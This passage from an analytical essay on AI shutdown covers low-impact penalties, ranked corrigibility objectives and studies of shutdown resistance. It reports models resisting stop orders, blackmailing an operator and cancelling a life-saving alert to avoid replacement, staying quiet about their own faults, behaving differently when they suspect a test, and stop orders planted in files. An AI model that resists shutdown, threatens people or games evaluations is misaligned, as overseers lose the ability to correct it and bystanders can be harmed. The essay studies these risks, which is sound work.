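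If the car is instructed to stop in the safest way, it drives on to the service area. By its estimate, this halves the risk of a crash. But the operator may have ordered the stop because the driving software is faulty. If the fault adds a 1 per cent chance of a crash for every minute of driving, twenty more minutes add about 18 percentage points to the risk, while fifteen seconds add only about a quarter of a point. The car's estimate leaves out this added risk because it has no information about the fault.

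An agent that is allowed to finish a safe stop can also use that permission as an excuse to delay. If it would rather keep going, it can nearly always find a safer place to stop further on, or one more load to lower first. Its operators may not be able to tell whether it is being careful or stalling.

A deadline limits the delay. For example, the car might have 15 seconds to pull over before a simple backup system brakes in the lane. To avoid that, the car must plan every journey so that it can stop safely within 15 seconds, perhaps by slowing down before a tunnel with no shoulder.

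Designers could go further and let the backup system handle the whole stop. The operator could then shut down the main agent immediately while a small, thoroughly checked program brought the car to rest. This is promising wherever a simple program can stop the system safely. It helps less with an electricity network if balancing supply and demand takes most of the agent's abilities.

### Penalising side effects

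A designer can't list every harm that a stop might do. Low-impact methods try to avoid the need for a list by penalising change in general. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u is its score for the task, R is a penalty for its impact on the world, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. The task score has an upper limit, so that no achievement is valuable enough to justify unlimited side effects.

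"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" measures an AI's impact by comparing the world where it runs with one where it was never switched on. The positions of atoms will always differ between the two worlds, so the comparison uses billions of varied facts that people might notice, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI has low impact if switching it on hardly changes the probabilities of these facts.

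The method depends on the choice of μ. Suppose the AI can paint a car with ordinary paint or with nanomachines. Ordinary paint gives a task score of 0.9 and an impact of 0.01, while nanomachines give a task score of 1 and an impact of 0.4. Doing nothing scores 0.

- If μ is below about 0.26, it uses nanomachines.
- If μ is between 0.26 and 90, it uses ordinary paint.
- If μ is above 90, it does nothing.

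That range is wide, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the real one might be narrow or might not exist. Operators could start with a very high μ and lower it a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction could make it dangerous.

Alexander Turner's *attainable utility preservation* measures impact by how much an action changes what the agent could go on to achieve. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give the penalty for taking action a in situation s as

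Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ |Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Q_i is the most the agent could achieve from then on if it pursued goal i. The sums run over a set of extra goals that designers choose for measurement.

Suppose there are three such goals, and the agent could score at most 10 on each after doing nothing. If it demolishes a bridge, its best score on one of them falls to 4, and the penalty is 6/30 = 0.2. If it takes over a power station, its best score on all three rises to 15, and the penalty is 15/30 = 0.5. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so the agent has a reason not to gather power.

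The measure concerns what the agent can achieve, so running over a pedestrian carries no penalty if it doesn't affect the agent's ability to pursue any of the chosen goals. Designers can add goals that depend on the pedestrian's safety, but then they are listing harms again. Naiff and Goel also report that an agent can get around a penalty on its own power by creating a subagent that it doesn't control.

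### Choosing what to compare with

An impact measure needs a baseline, which is the world that the agent's effects are measured against. Naiff and Goel discuss three.

If we penalize an agent for any difference from the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to prevent or reverse any change, including changes that people make.

An agent penalized for changes relative to the world in which it never acted has a reason to cancel out its own effects. This can be useful, as when a robot that opened a door to fetch groceries closes it again. But it can also cause harm, as in Arbital's example of an AI that cures cancer and then arranges enough other deaths to keep the death rate where it would have been.

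Measuring impact against the world in which the agent does nothing from now on avoids both problems but creates another that is directly relevant to shutdown. If a self-driving car is entering a bend, doing nothing means crashing, so the measure treats the crash as normal and counts steering as an impact.

The same would be true of a crane whose load falls when its agent does nothing. Dropping the load would count as no impact, while lowering it gently would count as some. So designers can't use this baseline to work out how to stop an agent safely, because it treats stopping as harmless. They could replace "do nothing" with a default such as "pull over" or "lower the load", but they would first have to work out the safe stop for each job.

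### When preventing harm counts as impact

Suppose an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and people ask a low-impact AI to aim the laser that could deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein say the AI would refuse, because saving the world changes the world enormously.

One proposal uses two AIs, each supplying one coordinate of the laser's aim. Each is designed to consider only what would happen if the other were off. Without the second coordinate, the laser would miss, so each AI can supply its own and still expect to have little impact. The method fails if the AIs can see each other running, and nobody could set it up in the few seconds before a load falls on someone.

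Shutdown raises the same difficulty. Arbital considers an AI told to shut down a nuclear plant. People would want it to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would release some. But if an AI cured cancer, people would want it to let hospitals lose income as a result. To tell welcome effects from unwelcome ones, the agent seems to need some knowledge of what people value, which low impact was meant to make unnecessary.

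Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changing what it could achieve, compared with doing nothing. Being stopped can count as impact too, because an agent that has shut down can achieve nothing further. The comparison with doing nothing helps if an operator is about to press the shutdown button. Doing nothing would then lead to shutdown, so an agent that disabled the button would greatly increase what it could achieve and be penalized heavily.

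But suppose nobody is about to press the button, and the agent discovers a dangerous fault in itself. If it says nothing, people have a 5 per cent chance of shutting it down, and its expected score on each of the chosen goals is 9.5. If it reports the fault, the chance of shutdown rises to 95 per cent and its expected score falls to 0.5. The penalty for reporting is 9/9.5, or about 0.95, far more than for demolishing the bridge, so the measure gives the agent a strong reason to keep quiet.

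Penalising only gains in ability would remove this reason and keep the penalty for disabling the button, but the agent could then destroy things without penalty. Designers could instead exempt any loss of ability that comes from an operator's decision to stop the agent. They would have to word the exemption so that it didn't also cover damage caused by the stop.

Arbital suggests a more modest use for these measures, deciding what the agent should ask its operators about. Before a stop, the agent could list the largest effects of stopping immediately, such as three tonnes of steel falling on a footpath, and the operators would judge which were acceptable. This seems the most practical use of an impact measure in a planned shutdown, but in an emergency there may be no time to read the list.

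### Nayebi's ranked objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes low impact one of five objectives and gives each a different weight. In order of priority, they are:

1. **Deference.** The agent scores 1 for proposing an action and waiting for a human's decision, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses points if it changes the chance that the off switch will work.
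3. **Truthfulness.** It scores 1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It pays a version of Turner's penalty, adapted for an agent that can't see everything about its situation.
5. **The task.** It scores between −B and B for useful work.

The weights must be far enough apart for the safety objectives to take priority. With B = 1, for example, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough if any impact incurs the full penalty of 1. Bypassing the human then scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, while waiting scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, so the agent always waits.

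Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, the best policy for such an agent is to wait, leave the switch working, tell the truth, minimize its impact, and only then pursue the task. Unlike the confident robot in the original game, this agent waits even for a poor decision-maker, because waiting itself earns the reward.

A second theorem allows for imperfect training. The chance that the agent violates one of its safety objectives is at most C(p + 4m), where p measures how far its planning falls short of the best possible, m measures how far its learned objectives differ from the intended ones, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is about 2.3. If p and m are both 0.002, the chance of a violation is at most about 2.3 per cent.

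The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. To get it, designers must either limit the size of the agent's rewards or make the agent discount future rewards so steeply that a reward one step away counts for less than a third as much as an immediate one. The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. If each step counts for 0.3 times as much as the one before, the bound for ten rounds is about 72,600 times the bound for one, so it gives no assurance about a long task unless the errors are tiny.

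Nayebi also shows that an agent can follow all these rules and still harm its user. In his example, an action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth, gets approval and takes the harmful action. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi therefore also assumes Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution. Caution means that stopping does no harm on average, so the framework assumes part of the protection that bystanders need from it.

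When there are many rounds, the stated condition for benefit can almost never hold, because it requires the task's expected value to be at least B even at the worst moment, and B is the most the task can ever be worth. Even if the agent achieved that maximum throughout, the guarantee would require its training and planning to be free of error.

Deference ranks above low impact, so the agent carries out a dangerous action if a human approves it, even if the action could harm third parties. The impact penalty also defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is. That definition is reasonable for a chatbot between messages, but not for a moving car, which keeps moving if the agent does nothing.

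Nayebi requires every subagent to inherit the same five objectives. If somebody tampers with a subagent, no general procedure can always determine whether it will ever break the rules. However, inspectors can efficiently check a limited number of steps, which could show whether the subagent stops safely in the next hour.

### People who depend on the agent

Conitzer worries that the AI in his sandboxes might reach the shutdown button only after years of useful work, when people had come to depend on it. He wants the AI to stop gracefully and quickly, but these goals can conflict. An AI operating a crane can lower the load in a minute and then stop, but if it runs a city's water supply, the city may need months to take back control.

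He suggests that people might return to an older, slightly less capable AI that never found a way to shut itself down. Whether this works depends on how soon the damage begins. A city whose reservoirs hold three days of water can wait one day for the older system to start, but if starting it takes ten days, the city has no water for a week. The older AI might also shut itself down if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, was what finally allowed the newer one to do so.

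Conitzer also suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves. An AI that could solve the puzzle and shut itself down would then do so on its first day, before anyone relied on it. This should make a late shutdown less likely, though a published discovery could still make it easy for the AI to solve a puzzle it otherwise never would have.

Dependence also affects agents that stop only when people tell them to, because it changes whether a sensible operator will do so. Suppose an AI develops a fault that makes running it worth −5 to the people it serves. A vigilant operator will stop it if stopping is worth 0, but will keep it running despite the fault if years of dependence have lowered the value of stopping to −20.

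Carey and Everitt's caution condition is meant to prevent this. To meet it, an agent that runs a waterworks might have to insist that the city keep trained staff and working manual controls. Whether the agent treats the loss of human skills as its own impact also depends on the baseline it uses. The loss counts if the agent compares the world with one in which it never acted, but if it compares the world with one in which it does nothing from now on, it has no reason to restore those skills once the staff have retired.

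To find out how much people have come to depend on the agent, operators can stop it for an hour and then for a day, while they can still restart it. If a city can't manage a planned one-day stop, it won't manage a sudden permanent one. But the company that runs the waterworks has a reason to skip these drills, because it pays for them and its customers would suffer most of the harm from an unplanned stop.

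## Whether trained systems resist shutdown, and at whose expense

Most of the arguments so far are about what an agent would do given certain goals. But developers train a modern AI system until it behaves well, rather than writing goals into it directly, so it may learn to pursue something other than what they intended. Whether it will resist shutdown depends on which goals training tends to produce and how the system applies them in new situations.

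### Which goals fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal. These functions can assign different rewards in situations the agent didn't meet in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour in training fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

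Suppose an agent is somewhere new and can either shut down or carry on. Shutting down brings a reward only once, while carrying on leads to places the agent can visit repeatedly, collecting a reward each time.

As an invented example, suppose shutdown is worth 10, three such places are worth 1, 2 and 3 per visit, and each step counts for half as much as the one before. Staying in the best place is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, so the agent shuts down. But if we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the three places, the agent carries on. For instance, if the first place is worth 10 per visit and shutdown is worth 1, staying there is worth 20.

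The agent saw none of these places in training, so the swapped reward function fits its training as well as the original does. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour avoiding it. With n such places, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, which is three quarters in this example and 99 per cent with 99 places. If training picks one of these reward functions at random, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

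The proof needs several other conditions, which Krakovna and Kramar hope later work will relax. The agent must care enough about later rewards, and it must be unable to return from the new situation to any it met in training. Rewards also cannot be negative, which excludes the death-seeking agents that Martin and colleagues studied.

Thorstad disputes the assumption that every training-compatible goal is equally likely. In his example, you come across an unattended albino snake and could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. You have never faced this choice, but you have learned enough about right and wrong to walk away. Under the assumption, an agent would have at most an even chance of walking away, because for each reward function that favours doing so, there is an equally likely one that favours theft. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems learn general features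 of situations, such as what theft is, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

This is a good reason not to treat n/(n + 1) as a forecast. But learning general features doesn't guarantee that a system will learn the right ones. The CoinRun agent also applied a lesson from its training, but the wrong one. A system rewarded mainly for finishing tasks might learn "finish the task" more firmly than "stop when told". Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and is sympathetic to adding more.

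### Whether resistance extends to catastrophes

Thorstad also argues that instrumental convergence doesn't show that agents would resist shutdown when doing so would lead to catastrophe. Staying in operation may help with a wide range of goals, but a catastrophe would undermine many of those goals. For example, an AI whose goal is to run a profitable business would have no customers left. Concluding that it would resist shutdown even then requires assumptions about what else it values and how much.

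*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) suggests a reply. It accepts that the convergence thesis often predicts little, because in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by how much power they bring. But it argues that the thesis is more useful when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Many of the catastrophes that worry people would involve such a chance. With that much power, the AI in the business example might be able to keep its customers, or change the world so that it no longer needed them.

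This reply makes it more plausible that an agent would seek power in such a situation, but not that it would do so regardless of the harm to people. An agent that cared enough about human welfare might use its power carefully or decline to take it. Thorstad's question about what agents will value is still unanswered.

Good behaviour in training may not show that a system will accept shutdown later. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with the wrong goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The rewards for behaving well would then reinforce those goals. Once the system noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. If so, training on shutdown requests might teach a system to comply only while people are watching.

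That argument is about future systems, and it assumes that training will produce broad, misaligned goals. It also implies that an experiment may give false reassurance if the system recognises that it is being tested.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Thorstad calls the study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive existing assessment of shutdown resistance. By his account, they gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

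In that version, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers said that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

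Thorstad cautions against concluding much from this, because it is one study of one task, the models could do no significant harm by continuing, and most of the serious difficulty was with Grok 4. He thinks most of the results from the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

The other models' results are less reassuring than they seem. A model counted as resisting only if it answered later problems, so a weaker model might have tried to carry on and failed. It is also worrying that the three most capable models were the ones that resisted so often.

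Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested three leading models with clearer instructions in 2025. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the researchers told the models that they could shut themselves down by asking for the next task. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had strongly valued their own survival, this explanation should have made them resist more.

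These results suggest that the models were trying to finish their task, not to stay alive. But Russell's coffee robot doesn't value its own survival either, so the theory predicts resistance for the sake of a task.

The more encouraging finding is that a clear instruction could take priority over the task. But the task also came from an instruction, and a goal acquired in training might be harder to override. Operators would also have to anticipate every situation where their instructions might be unclear.

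### Stop orders during software work

A model may see a maths test interrupted by a shutdown as a puzzle. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary setting. They took records of AI agents doing software jobs, cut each one short, inserted an order to stop, and observed how a model responded. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check a digital signature to verify that the order came from its operator.

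The study tested seven models on 50 records from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 are standard test sets, while SWE-chat contains real developers' conversations with AI. Six versions of the order and ten interruption points brought the total to 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

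Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In another set, they hid a stop order, as an attacker might, in a file or database result that the agent read while working. The agent was supposed to ignore this order and keep working. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without check | Stopped for a planted order |
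|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine shutdown orders but also stopped for most of the planted ones, while Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted orders but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Ignoring genuine orders may be partly sensible caution, since Fable 5 obeyed every one on Terminal-Bench when it could check the signature.

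Models didn't always stop after checking the signature on an order. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of failures came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. These failures made up a little under 1 per cent of all SWE-chat tests, but doubt about the order's source can't explain them.

Many failures would be easy for an operator to miss. When there was no signature check, the models carried on with the task in 77 per cent of their non-compliant responses, without refusing or postponing the shutdown.

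Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to classify the reasons the models gave. On SWE-chat, the most common reason, given in 26 per cent of failures, was that the task came first. On Terminal-Bench, 39 per cent of failures involved suspicion about the order. Qwen produced most of the suspicious responses, few of which used the signature check.

A model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour, but the differences in compliance between the six orders also suggest that unfinished work was part of the cause. In all three collections, models complied most often when told that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use their changes. On SWE-bench, they complied least often when told to stop because they had nearly used up their computing budget. Kimi K3 responded to one such order by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

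Failure rates also depended on when the order arrived. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 1.6 per cent when the order came near the beginning of the records and 6.1 per cent when it came near the end, with less work left. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent between the same points, largely because it less often treated the order as suspicious.

These tests begin when the stop order arrives, so they cover only part of the shutdown problem. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would look fully compliant. The models tested also get their goals from their instructions, and a model pursuing a misaligned goal learned in training might resist more.

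### When stopping or carrying on harms bystanders

One of the six orders tells the agent that a live service is down and that people need the agent's computing resources to fix it. Kimi K3 failed to comply with this order in 7.4 per cent of the SWE-chat tests. In a real emergency, failing to comply could delay the repair and harm customers, even if the agent had no wish to harm them.

The planted orders show the opposite danger. If an agent manages a hospital's supplies, a stranger who can put text into one of its files may be able to stop it. Requiring a signature on shutdown orders should help, but the agent may then ignore a bystander who has seen a real danger. A public emergency stop button would have to work without a signature, and designers would then have to prevent people from abusing it.

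Biyani and colleagues didn't test whether agents stop safely. They blocked the commands the models proposed, so an abrupt stop couldn't damage anything. They also counted a model as non-compliant if it issued another task command or postponed the shutdown.

Suppose an agent is told to shut down when it has moved half of a shop's records to a new database. If it stops at once, customers may lose their orders. If it first restores the old database, which takes one command, it fails the test. Training agents to do well on this test might teach them to stop at once even when that does harm, like the construction agent that lets go of its heavy machinery.

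Researchers could test for a safe stop by letting the agent work on a copy of the shop's system, ordering it to stop halfway through, and checking whether customers could still place orders. They would also need to set a time limit for the clean-up.

### Threats against people in fictional companies

Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a chance to harm someone to avoid being replaced. They tested 16 models from several developers, according to *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025). In the best-known scenario, a model working for a fictional company read emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that the person behind the decision was having an affair.

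Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of tests, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life. Most of the models cancelled the alert, causing the executive's death, when they faced replacement and also had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

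The researchers said that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and they called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived". In real use, a model could usually object, ask for help or find another way to pursue its goal, so the rates are poor estimates of how often models would do these things outside a test. But they are good evidence that training had not reliably taught these models to accept failure when the alternative was serious harm to a person.

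In the blackmail scenario, the model threatened the person who had decided to replace it. This fits the earlier expectation that threats made to avoid shutdown will mostly target operators. Carrying out the threat could also have hurt that person's family, who had no part in the decision.

These scenarios don't test an agent that wants to be shut down. Researchers could test one by reversing the blackmail scenario. A model trained to seek shutdown would learn that its operators planned to keep it running for another year, and that it could change their minds by threatening someone. The researchers could then see whether it made the threat, kept working or looked for a harmless way to stop. Cullen and colleagues' training is closer to this than the blackmail tests are, but it taught a model to vary how long it ran, not to seek shutdown or end its work safely.

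### What later models do

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning none resorted to blackmail. Anthropic thinks the earlier behaviour came mainly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Its later safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not do enough to discourage the behaviour in models that used tools.

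Anthropic's attempts to fix this also provide evidence about how training carries over to new situations. It first trained a model on examples very similar to the tests, in which an AI declined to do something harmful. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When Anthropic rewrote the examples to include the AI's reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

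Anthropic achieved the same improvement with much less training data by using conversations in which the AI advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma. In another experiment, it trained a model on documents about the values it wanted Claude to have and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

These results support Thorstad's claim that models learn general lessons from their training, but they also show that the lessons can be too narrow. After training on artificial scenarios like the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very unlike those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

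The perfect scores also need some caution. Anthropic chose not to report full results from tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 that covered blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, according to a passage the software developer Simon Willison quotes from the model's system card, Anthropic's published report on its safety and abilities. The model's outputs had often identified the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real situation.

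Later models from other developers have given mixed results. *TrustMI* (2026) tested six openly available models in a version of the blackmail scenario where they had an explicit goal and faced replacement. Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76 per cent of tests, and the other five never did. The samples were small, so the true rate for each of those five could plausibly be as high as 13 per cent. Qwen's rate ranged from 8 to 92 per cent when the researchers varied an internal setting intended to control how much the model trusted its user.

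*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a smaller test, with 48 runs of the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. The models mostly refused, and where their answers to the blackmail scenario were cut short, their reasoning was heading towards refusal. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Models may have read about these scenarios during training, so refusing in them is weaker evidence than refusing in an unfamiliar situation.

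### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers want assurance that an agent that shuts down in testing will also shut down in use. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* proves two results of this kind for small changes between testing and use. They are compatible with an earlier result by Krakovna, one of the paper's co-authors, because hers concerns a situation so new that the agent can't reach any familiar one from it.

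The first result covers agents that earn close to the highest possible reward. Suppose that in testing, every agent within 2 points of the best possible reward shuts down in fewer than 100 steps on average. Then in a similar enough setting, every agent within 1 point of the best shuts down in fewer than 101 steps on average, provided it doesn't "play dead". Two settings are similar if their situations offer similar rewards and lead to similar situations afterwards.

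An agent plays dead by entering a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. For example, it might suspend itself after arranging to wake an hour later. Even a tiny change in the setting can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down for good. This is particularly dangerous for people who approach or repair a machine because they think it is off.

Designers also need to know what reward the agent is pursuing, and they often won't if it learned the wrong goal in training. The second result doesn't require this knowledge and can apply to language models. It represents a model's input as a list of numbers and assumes that a small change in those numbers can change the output only by a limited amount. This assumption limits how quickly the chance of shutdown can fall as inputs become less like those used in testing.

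That limit may be too loose to reassure anyone. In the maths test, stronger wording cut Grok 4's rate of resistance from 67 to 2 per cent, so an accurate limit for such a model would have to allow for large changes in its behaviour.

Even when the results apply, they guarantee less than an operator might expect. An agent can count as safe if it resists shutdown for a while or improperly influences the decision to stop it, as long as it eventually shuts down. A crane that kept moving for ten minutes after a stop order could meet the definition, even if it injured someone in that time. Designers can add a time limit to the definition, but must then prove that the agent meets the limit.

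A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two settings. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that each of their records came from a test. After the stop order, the average estimate was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat it was 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave to records of real use.

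The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary software work. But the stop order made those records look much more like tests, raising the average from 0.43 to 0.79. A model under test might also notice clues that the judges missed.

Four of the seven models had no failures in roughly 3,000 SWE-chat tests each. Even if those tests had been independent, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have had about a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures. The tests came from only 50 sessions, so the uncertainty is greater.

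OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures doesn't prove a system is reliable across settings. A coding assistant that ignores one stop order in 1,000 may waste only a little computing time, but the same failure rate could be unacceptable for an agent that operates cranes above a public footpath.
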